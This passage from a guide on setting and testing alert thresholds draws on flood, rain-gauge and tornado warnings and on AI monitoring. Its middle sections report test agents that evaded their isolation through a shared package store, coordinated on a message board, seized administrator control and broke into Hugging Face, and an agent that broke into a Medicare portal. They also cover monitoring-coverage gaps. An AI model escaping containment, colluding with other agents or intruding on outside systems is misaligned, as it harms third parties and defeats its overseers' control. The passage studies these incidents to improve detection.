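The developer usually doesn't need to confirm that every example is harmless. If one action in a million is harmful, a random sample of 100,000 has only about a one in ten chance of containing a harmful one. Someone should still read the hundred highest-scoring examples, because any harmful action in the sample is likely to be among them. To measure the detection rate, the developer also needs harmful examples, real or staged.

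### When the trigger drifts

A trigger that was set correctly can become wrong within months, even if nobody changes it. For example, the system may gain customers who do security work. If they account for 2% of actions and the monitor wrongly flags 5% of what they do, false alerts double from 10,000 to 20,000 a day. A new version of the model may also phrase its reasoning differently, which shifts all the scores a little. If harmless scores follow a bell curve, a rise of half a standard deviation increases false alerts from 10,000 to about 48,000 a day.

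Longer tasks have a similar effect on monitors that count warning signs over a whole session. In Pollanen's example, doubling the data collected on each person would raise the number of signs an innocent person shows by chance from five to ten on average. With the threshold still at 15, false alerts in a city of a million would rise from 226 to about 83,000. Pollanen concludes that any fixed threshold of this kind eventually fails as the data grow. AI agents are working on longer and longer tasks, so a monitor would stay useful for longer if its count reset for each hour of work or its threshold rose with session length.

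A downward shift in scores is more dangerous because it looks like an improvement. If all scores fall by half a standard deviation, false alarms drop from 10,000 to about 1,700 a day, but the detection rate also drops, from 95% to 87%. A monitored system may also come to produce less informative signals, so a lack of alarms doesn't prove that the system is behaving well.

Drift is easiest to see in the daily number of alerts. If alerts were independent, a daily count averaging 10,000 would vary by only about 100, so a lasting change of a few per cent would be obvious within days. Real counts vary more because alerts arrive in bursts and follow the working week, so the developer should compare each day's count with the spread in its own records. It also helps to track the median score, which moves when all scores shift, and the share of alerts that reviewers confirm.

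To find the cause, the developer can keep a fixed set of old transcripts and rescore them every week. If their scores have changed, the monitor has changed. If only the live scores have changed, the users, the tasks or the monitored model must have changed.

It makes sense to recalibrate the trigger whenever the developer changes the model, the monitor or the agents' tools, and whenever the alert count leaves its usual range. But someone should find out why the count changed before changing the trigger. A system that automatically raised the trigger to keep the number of alerts constant would also raise it if hundreds of agents started misbehaving at once.

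### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks, on an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, with some safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to have no contact with one another or the internet, but they got around this through Artifactory, a store of software packages that they shared. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board they had improvised there, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

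The table follows OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), with times in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert reports a port sweep, a search for open connections on other machines; on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | An alert follows the failure of Artifactory; staff find that agents have taken administrator control and rebuild it |
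| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server gives the agents internal data |
| 11–13 July | The agents take over parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken in |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert reports unusual requests involving Artifactory |
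| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack |

The alert of 19 July came eight days and seven hours after the first leak of Hugging Face's data. It was partly luck, because the agents' activity that triggered it was on OpenAI's own systems and played no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI lists no alert during the attack itself. Staff connected the alert to the attack a day later, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the first attempts to stop the tests, agents read 956 stored secrets and took full control of one of the machines that ran Artifactory.

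A lower trigger would not have helped on 27 June, because the alert had already gone off. A port sweep during a hacking test is weak evidence of a problem, which may be why staff let the run continue. But they had also found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a stepping stone into the network, and neither was part of the test. The leaders who handled the 5 July alert did not know about the message board or what it meant, although a team had seen one in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as missing and failing to act on several warnings. OpenAI uses milder wording but accepts that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. METR's remit did not cover OpenAI's investigation process, so the detection timeline relies on the company's account.

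OpenAI's monitoring also had a gap in coverage. It already checked its models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning they write out before they act, but mainly where staff used the models for coding, and less in research and testing. A monitor that catches 95% of the harmful actions it checks, but checks only half of them, catches 47.5% overall. OpenAI also could not have safely calibrated a monitor on that week's traffic. METR puts the number of agents launched in the tens of thousands, so the 1,200 on the message board were more than 1% of them. A trigger set to flag 0.1% of activity would have treated most of their behaviour as normal.

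OpenAI has since extended this monitoring to training and testing of its frontier models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has access to tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and if the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop a test automatically when nobody answers the page. Under the new rule, staff need a reason to let a run continue, whereas on 27 June they needed one to stop it. The change suits tests because pausing one causes little disruption.

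OpenAI claims that the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach, which is plausible because the agents started the new message board two and a half days before it. But OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying this attack, so the claim is weak evidence of how well the system would work against a different one. Alerts had also reached staff twice before the attack without preventing it, so the duty to pause may matter more than the earlier page. OpenAI doesn't give a false alarm rate for the new system. If staff got 50 severe pages a day and couldn't resolve a tenth of them in time, they would have to pause five activities a day and would be under pressure to call alerts false more quickly.

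### The Medicare portal

The July attack led OpenAI to search its older records, where it found a break-in that no alert is known to have caught. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from government documents released on 23 November 2026. The agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. A monitor for repeated attempts to get past access controls might have caught it before it turned to the Medicare portal.

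OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company then waited 29 days before emailing Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff there saw the email a day and a half later, in a daily check of the inbox, and took the portal offline four days later, on 15 September. OpenAI's delays account for 83 of the 88 days between the incident and the shutdown, so checking the inbox more often would have made little difference.

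Services Australia hadn't noticed the break-in either. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that it "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, but had learned to inform people sooner, even with partial information. As with the Júcar basin authority's flow figures, an early message marked as unchecked would have been more useful to the recipient.

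An early message may be wrong. OpenAI's September email reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, apologises for the incidents and for the company's response. The statement, as reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved, but still reports no sign that it saw anyone's medical records. The first message was inaccurate despite the 29-day wait, and anyone who relied on it needed the correction as promptly as the original.

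Searching old records can find what live monitors missed, but it has the same problem of volume. The review that found the Medicare incident covered billions of runs, and a false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce a million false alerts per billion. By October OpenAI was using its own models to search about 50 petabytes of data, which cost more than $500,000 a day, and had notified over 100 organisations. Such a search can show which systems need repair, but it comes too late to stop an agent while it is acting.

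The government documents also include an email from a ministerial aide that cites news reports of new deadlines for OpenAI to report incidents publicly: six business days for those ready for disclosure and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. The Medicare email took 21 business days from the date by which OpenAI had documented the incident. Australia is considering a law that would make such reports compulsory, and OpenAI told the hearing that it would welcome one. A deadline that starts when a company documents an incident would not affect the first 54 days, which only better monitoring can shorten.

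## Testing whether an alert threshold works

OpenAI claims that its new monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. Most evidence for alert thresholds likewise comes from applying a new rule to past events, because testers don't want to wait for another disaster. The result depends heavily on what the tester counts as an event, a timely alert and a false alarm, so the tester should define all three before looking at how the rule performed.

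### Replaying the record

For the flood office, the event is the river reaching 4.00 m at the embankment. People need up to an hour to leave, so a warning counts as a hit only if it comes at least 60 minutes before the river reaches that level. Suppose that in ten past floods the rule would have warned more than an hour ahead six times, 20 to 60 minutes ahead twice, less than 20 minutes ahead once, and not at all once. The detection rate is 60% with a minimum lead time of an hour, 80% with a minimum of 20 minutes, and 90% with no minimum. A tester who chose the minimum after seeing these figures could report any of the three rates. The lead time also needs a maximum, because otherwise a warning three weeks before a flood would count as a hit.

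The results of a test also depend on how large an event must be to count. *Using digital traces to build prospective and real-time county-level early warning systems* tests warnings of COVID-19 outbreaks in American counties. Its simplest method gave 617 false alarms, but the paper also reports 252 "warnings with an increase", apparently cases where infections rose too little to count as an outbreak. A slightly looser definition of an outbreak would turn some of those warnings into hits.

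The tester then runs the rule on the recorded data in the order the office received it. On the day of the Valencia flood, the Júcar basin authority measured the Poyo's flow at 15:50 but emailed the figure at 16:13. A replay that released the figure at 15:50 would make it available 23 minutes too early, and at the rate the Poyo later rose, the flow would grow 1.7-fold in that time. For the same reason, the replay should use the original figures instead of later corrections, and it shouldn't calculate a "normal" average from years that had not happened yet.

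The replay should also include gaps in the data. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (Tematelewo, 2024) compared four ways of detecting blocked rain gauges from the readings of neighbouring gauges. A mixture model, which the African weather network TAHMO has used since 2019, often did best. But the model can't check a gauge if any of its chosen neighbours fails to report, and on a typical day this rules out more than half of TAHMO's gauges. The Kenyan test used only the 23 stations with nearly complete data, so the scores don't reflect how often missing reports prevent the model from checking a gauge.

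Finally, the tester should count events instead of readings. Suppose nine floods last three hours each and a tenth lasts two days. With a reading every 15 minutes, the long flood accounts for 192 of the 300 flood readings, so a rule that catches only the long flood detects 64% of flood readings but 10% of floods. The 15 cases of high water in the White Cart study may also have come from fewer than 15 floods. Similarly, if an alert switches on and off six times in one storm and the duty officer goes out once, the tester should count one false alarm.

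### Scoring detection, false alarms and delay together

In the outbreak study, combining several data sources reduced the false alarms from 617 to 110. A method that never gave a warning would have had no false alarms, so the reduction means little without the number of outbreaks detected. The critical success index, also called the threat score, is the number of hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms, so it accounts for both kinds of error. It leaves out the cases where there was no event and no alert, so days without events can't inflate it. Finley's tornado forecasts score 28 ÷ 123, or 0.23, while never forecasting a tornado scores 0.

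The index gives misses and false alarms equal weight. Suppose one rule has nine hits, one miss and five false alarms over ten floods, and another has six hits, four misses and no false alarms. Both score 0.6. If a response costs 5 and avoids a loss of 100, the first rule costs 170 and the second 430. The index also rises with the base rate. With a trigger of 3.0 m on its noon readings, the flood office scores 0.05 if 1% of days end in a flood and 0.34 if 10% do, so the index isn't a fair way to compare offices on rivers that flood at different rates.

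Delay needs a separate measure. For a fault that lasts until someone notices it, a useful one is the *activity monitoring operating characteristic* (AMOC), a curve that plots false alarms against average detection delay. Each point on the curve is one setting of the trigger. A perfect rule would be in the lower left corner, with no delay and no false alarms.

Tematelewo used this curve for the blocked gauges, which are hard to detect because they report zero, the correct reading on most days. Tematelewo took a year of real rain records from 81 gauges in Oklahoma and 23 in Kenya, chose some gauges at random and set their readings to zero from a certain date until the end of the year. Only the first alarm on each gauge counted, because that alarm sends out a technician. An alarm on a working gauge, or before the blockage began, was false.

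One of the methods, kernel regression, estimates the rain at a gauge from the other gauges, giving more weight to those nearby. It raises an alarm when the gauge's reading differs greatly from the estimate for several days. The table shows the lowest false alarm ratio (Tematelewo calls it the false alarm rate) at each average delay, with 5% of gauges blocked and settings that miss 5% of blockages.

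| Average delay | Kernel regression, Oklahoma | Kernel regression, Kenya | Mixture model, Oklahoma | Mixture model, Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 50% | 78% | 15% | – |
| 30 days | 3% | 45% | 0% | 15% |
| 60 days | 0% | 15% | 0% | 15% |
| 90 days | 0% | 15% | 0% | 7% |

In Oklahoma, waiting 30 days instead of 15 removes nearly all of kernel regression's false alarms. In Kenya the same wait leaves 45%, probably because rain there is less frequent and more local, so evidence of a blockage builds slowly. TAHMO already had a satellite check that took about 90 days, so a slower method would have been little use.

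The scoring counts the delay for an undetected blockage up to the end of the year, so the average delay depends partly on when the record stops. It also excludes any gauge with an alarm before its blockage from both the miss rate and the average delay, which makes an oversensitive rule look better at detection than it is. For the flood office, the share of floods with at least an hour's warning is a better measure than average delay, because five hours' warning of one flood doesn't make up for no warning of the next.

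### How little a few events prove

Suppose a rule has caught 13 of 15 floods, or 87%. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true detection rates that are compatible with this result at 95% confidence. For *n* events:

(hits + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(hits × misses ÷ *n* + 0.96)) ÷ (*n* + 3.84)

This record is consistent with a rule that catches anywhere from 62% to 96% of floods, so the rule could be missing more than a third of them.

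An alert that has never missed an event may still have a high miss rate if it has been tested on only a few events. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of no misses in *n* events is (1 − *m*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *m* is about 3 ÷ *n*. This is the *rule of three*. With no misses in 20 floods, the miss rate could still be up to about 15%. Showing that it is below 5% takes about 60 floods without a miss, or 30 years on a river that floods twice a year.

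The Kenyan gauge results have the same weakness. About one of the 23 gauges (5%) was blocked in each run, so the 20 runs behind each figure contained only about 20 blockages. A 5% miss rate therefore means about one missed blockage, which is compatible with a true miss rate of anywhere from 1% to 24%.

The false alarm rate can be almost as uncertain. An office that had four false alarms in two years could have a long-run average of anywhere from one every two years to five a year.

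To compare two rules, the tester should run both on the same events and look only at those where the results differ. If the rules are equally good, each of these events is like a coin toss. When one rule catches 13 floods and the other 11, they may have differed on only two. The first rule would have to do better on six out of six before luck became an unlikely explanation, because one of two equally good rules would win all six only about 3% of the time.

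The office can get more test events by including lower peaks. If the river passes 3.5 m ten times as often as it passes 4.00 m, using the lower level gives the office ten times as many chances to test the gauge, the timing and the staff. But the smaller peaks can't show whether the rule works in conditions that occur only in the largest floods, such as water spreading over the flood plain.

### How the record can mislead

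An alert can look false if the response to it prevents the problem. Suppose a tank's high-level alarm goes off 20 times, and the tank would have overflowed 12 of those times without a response. Operators close the valve in time in nine of those 12 cases. A log of overflows then shows 3 hits and 17 false alarms, which gives a false alarm ratio of 85% when the true figure is 40%. An engineer who raised the trigger because of this log would weaken the alarm partly on the basis of overflows it had helped prevent.

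The simplest remedy is to score alerts against something that the response can't change. Evacuating a town doesn't lower the river, so the flood office should score its warnings against the water level rather than deaths. But closing a valve changes the level in the tank, so the engineer has to estimate from the flow and the remaining space whether the tank would have overflowed. AI developers have a harder problem, because if a company holds back a dangerous model, nobody can calculate which attacks would have followed.

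The record used as the truth also has errors. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, explain that an American tornado warning counts as a false alarm even when officials can't confirm whether there was a tornado. If 40 of 100 warnings are correct but officials confirm only 32, the false alarm ratio appears to be 68% instead of 60%. Errors can also make a warning service look better than it is. Suppose a service warns of 60 out of 100 tornadoes, and surveyors find 95% of those 60, because they know where to look, but only 70% of the other 40. The detection rate then appears to be 67% instead of 60%.

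The Kenyan rain records may contain similar errors, because TAHMO's checks are less strict and its repairs slower than Oklahoma's. Some gauges labelled as working could have been blocked, in which case the alarms on them were correct.

A trigger also looks more reliable than it is when it is tested on the same events used to tune it. If the flood office lowers its trigger until it catches all 15 floods on record, the trigger ends up just below the lowest of 15 readings. The next flood has a 1 in 16 chance of giving a lower reading still, so the expected miss rate is about 6%, even though the trigger misses none of the recorded floods. Trying many rules makes this worse. If 20 rules each catch 80% of floods and their results are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one of them catches 14 or more of the 15.

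The tester can avoid this by tuning the rule on some years and testing it on others. Tematelewo trained the models on one year and tested them on the next, but used the test results to choose the settings that missed 5% of blockages. Settings chosen in advance would probably do worse. If there have been very few floods, the office can tune the rule on all but one, test it on that one, and repeat this for each flood. The most convincing test is to fix the rule and run it alongside the old one for a few seasons without issuing its alerts.

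### Simulations of lost trust

A threshold can pass all these tests and still fail if people ignore the alert. Many forecasters worry about a *cry-wolf effect*, in which false alarms make people less likely to respond to the next warning. Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2022), in *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*, call its existence "still debatable". Their simulation assumes the effect, so it can show what would follow from a loss of trust but not whether people lose trust.

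In one model, a community's trust in flood warnings is a number from 0 to 1. In the basic version, trust rises by 0.1 after a hit and falls by 0.1 after a miss or a false alarm. It therefore grows only when hits outnumber misses and false alarms combined, meaning the critical success index is above 0.5. How well people protect themselves depends equally on trust and their memory of past floods. In one 1,000-year run, false alarms between years 430 and 440 reduced trust so much that a flood in year 452 did more damage than in a version without trust, even though the warning was correct.

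If responses cost nothing and the trust effect is left out, the best policy in the model is to warn at almost any probability of flooding. Adding the effect raises the best threshold, because each false alarm makes later floods more damaging. Trust matters most behind high embankments, where floods are so rare that the forecaster has few chances to regain it.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Determining the threshold of issuing flash flood warnings*, simulated 500 residents of Liulin, a Chinese town where a flash flood killed 21 people in 2021 despite warnings. Each resident decided whether to leave based on both the official warnings and what the neighbours were doing. When residents gave the warnings a weight of at least 0.6 out of 1, everyone reached a shelter in time. When they gave the warnings less weight, many stayed because their neighbours were also waiting.

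The best threshold was lower when forecasts were more accurate, because the office could then catch more floods without many extra false alarms. It was higher if residents reacted badly to false alarms and lower if they reacted badly to misses. When forecasts were less accurate and residents were quick to lose trust, casualties at every threshold stayed above 75% of what they would have been without warnings. Zhang and colleagues assumed the loss of trust rather than measuring it, left out the cost of evacuating, and assumed that nobody leaves without a warning, even in heavy rain.

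### What people did after false alarms

Survey results are much less consistent. Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States in 2016. An average of about 87% of tornado warnings in the respondents' counties had been false, but respondents put the figure at 39%, and their estimates didn't correlate with the actual percentages. The actual percentage didn't predict whether respondents had taken protective action after a warning. Those who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted.

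Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed people within a month of a tornado warning or other severe weather event. Each extra percentage point in a county's actual false alarm ratio was associated with about 2% lower odds of taking protective action. They urge significant caution in interpreting this result.

Chance alone probably doesn't explain why the two studies disagree. For a county with a false-alarm ratio ten points higher, the figures from Trainor and colleagues imply odds of acting that are 7% to 28% lower, at 95% confidence. The figures from Lim and colleagues imply a range from 3% lower to 15% higher in one pair of surveys, and from 6% lower to 13% higher in the other. The studies covered different regions and years, and counties with many false alarms may differ in ways that neither study measured.

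Trainor and colleagues also found that people's impressions of how often alarms were false didn't follow the actual ratio. If the effect they measured is real, it probably doesn't come from people counting false alarms, as the simulated residents do. Under the simulated trust rule, warnings that are false 87% of the time would soon reduce trust to zero. Yet the people Lim and colleagues surveyed thought that about 65% of tornado alerts were accurate.

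Other evidence is just as divided. Trainor and colleagues cite earlier studies of hurricanes and floods that found no cry-wolf effect. They also cite an analysis of casualty records in which a higher false alarm ratio raised the likelihood of tornado deaths and injuries by 29% to 40%. In a French survey for *VigiFlood* (2020), 17.65% of people reported being less vigilant after what they saw as a false alert. That percentage fits 6 people out of 34, and if the sample was that small, the true share could be from 8% to 34%. French alerts cover a whole department, so people in the parts that stay dry may see a correct alert as false.

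Nautilus quotes a resident of Carnation, an American town with repeated false siren alarms, who would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. Her account shows that false alarms can reduce trust, but not how common this is. A false alarm doesn't always reduce trust. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* cites the 1976–77 evacuation around La Soufrière on Guadeloupe, which later reviews judged justified although the feared eruption never came. (The paper mistakenly places the volcano on Saint Vincent, which has another of the same name.) Failures to warn before the eruptions of Ontake in 2014 and Whakaari in 2019 drew lasting criticism.

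The evidence is more worrying for people who get many alerts in a short time. In laboratory tests for *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, a warning sound helped people spot road hazards about 0.4 seconds sooner, even when a fifth of the warnings were badly timed. When the errors included false alarms, the benefit disappeared. The two experiments also differed in how common hazards were, which may explain part of the difference in results.

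If false alarms make later public warnings only slightly less effective, they justify only a small increase in the threshold. Suppose a response costs 5 and avoids a loss of 100, and each false alarm makes the next real warning 2% less effective. That adds 2 to the cost of a false alarm and raises the threshold from 5% to 6.9%. An office can get a better estimate of the effect by recording how many people act after each warning than by relying on tornado surveys.

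### Tests that need no disaster

Some parts of an alert system can be tested hundreds of times a year. In an *injection test*, the tester adds an artificial event to real data, as Tematelewo did with the zeros. The flood office could take recorded readings from quiet days, add a rise of 0.5 m an hour and measure how long the rule takes to react. The noise and gaps in the data would still be real. If the rule catches all 300 of 300 injected floods, its miss rate for floods of that kind is below about 1%.

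A test shows only how well a threshold detects the kinds of event included in it. Several methods worked well when the blocked gauges were scattered at random. But when three or more neighbouring gauges at the edge of the Kenyan network failed together, as they might after a dust storm, no method could keep the false alarm ratio at or below 20% while missing only 5% of faults. The tests used complete blockages, and a half-blocked gauge that reads low would probably be harder to find. Tests should therefore include faults that affect several sensors at once and changes that are only just large enough to matter.

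A *proof test* checks a sensor by changing the thing it measures, for example by raising the water around a float. It finds faults that stay hidden until the alarm has to work. If such faults occur at a steady rate and each test finds them all:

share of time out of action ≈ faults per year × years between tests ÷ 2

A switch that fails once in 20 years on average is out of action 2.5% of the time with yearly tests and 0.2% with monthly ones. But a test can miss some faults. The one at Texas City lifted a float with a rod, so it couldn't detect that the float leaked. If a yearly test misses a fifth of faults and only an overhaul every ten years finds them, the switch is out of action about 7% of the time, and the missed faults account for 5 of those 7 percentage points. More frequent testing can reduce only the other 2 points, so a more realistic test would help more.

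Drills test the human stages. The office sends a test reading through the normal system, ideally at night or on a holiday, and records when each person sees it, decides and acts. Suppose its delay budget allows 120 minutes but the drill takes 155, because the first person on the list didn't answer the phone. On a river rising by 0.5 m an hour, the office would have to lower the trigger by 0.29 m to make up for the extra 35 minutes, so adding a second person to the list is the simpler fix.

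Everyone who receives a test message needs to know it is a test, and testing public sirens has drawbacks. Nautilus reports that one resident of Carnation leaves town every Wednesday to avoid the test siren. Nearly 7% of the people interviewed by Trainor and colleagues thought that "false alarm" meant a siren test or a malfunction. Most drills can stop just before sounding the siren, as long as someone tests the siren itself occasionally.

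### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Most alerts are false although the false alarm rate is low | Real events are rare | Add a second check with different blind spots |
| The alert keeps switching on and off | Noise near the trigger | Add a deadband or an off-delay |
| Alerts are correct but too late | Old readings, heavy smoothing or slow validation | Time each stage, shorten the cheapest one, and use the rate of rise or a forecast |
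| Events occur without an alert while all the sensors agree | A bias or fault that the sensors share | Compare them with a different kind of instrument |
| The reading stays still when it should change | A frozen sensor | Compare the reading with its expected value and give it an expiry time |
| No data arrive | A failed sensor or connection, possibly because of the event itself | Use heartbeats and decide in advance what to assume |
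| The rule did well on past events but does badly in use | Tuning on the test events, or a replay with data that arrived later | Retest on unseen events with data as the office received them |
| The number of alerts changes for no clear reason | A change in the sensor, the monitor, the users or the real danger | Rescore a fixed set of old cases before moving the trigger |
| Nearly all alerts look false, but losses are low | Responses are preventing the harm | Score the hazard, or estimate what would have happened without a response |
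| An AI model's score stays just below its trigger | Weak elicitation, or a test at its ceiling | Improve elicitation, use harder tasks and treat the result as inconclusive |
| Alerts arrive but nobody acts | Too many alerts, unclear wording or no clear responsibility | Limit alerts per person, name who must act and run timed drills |
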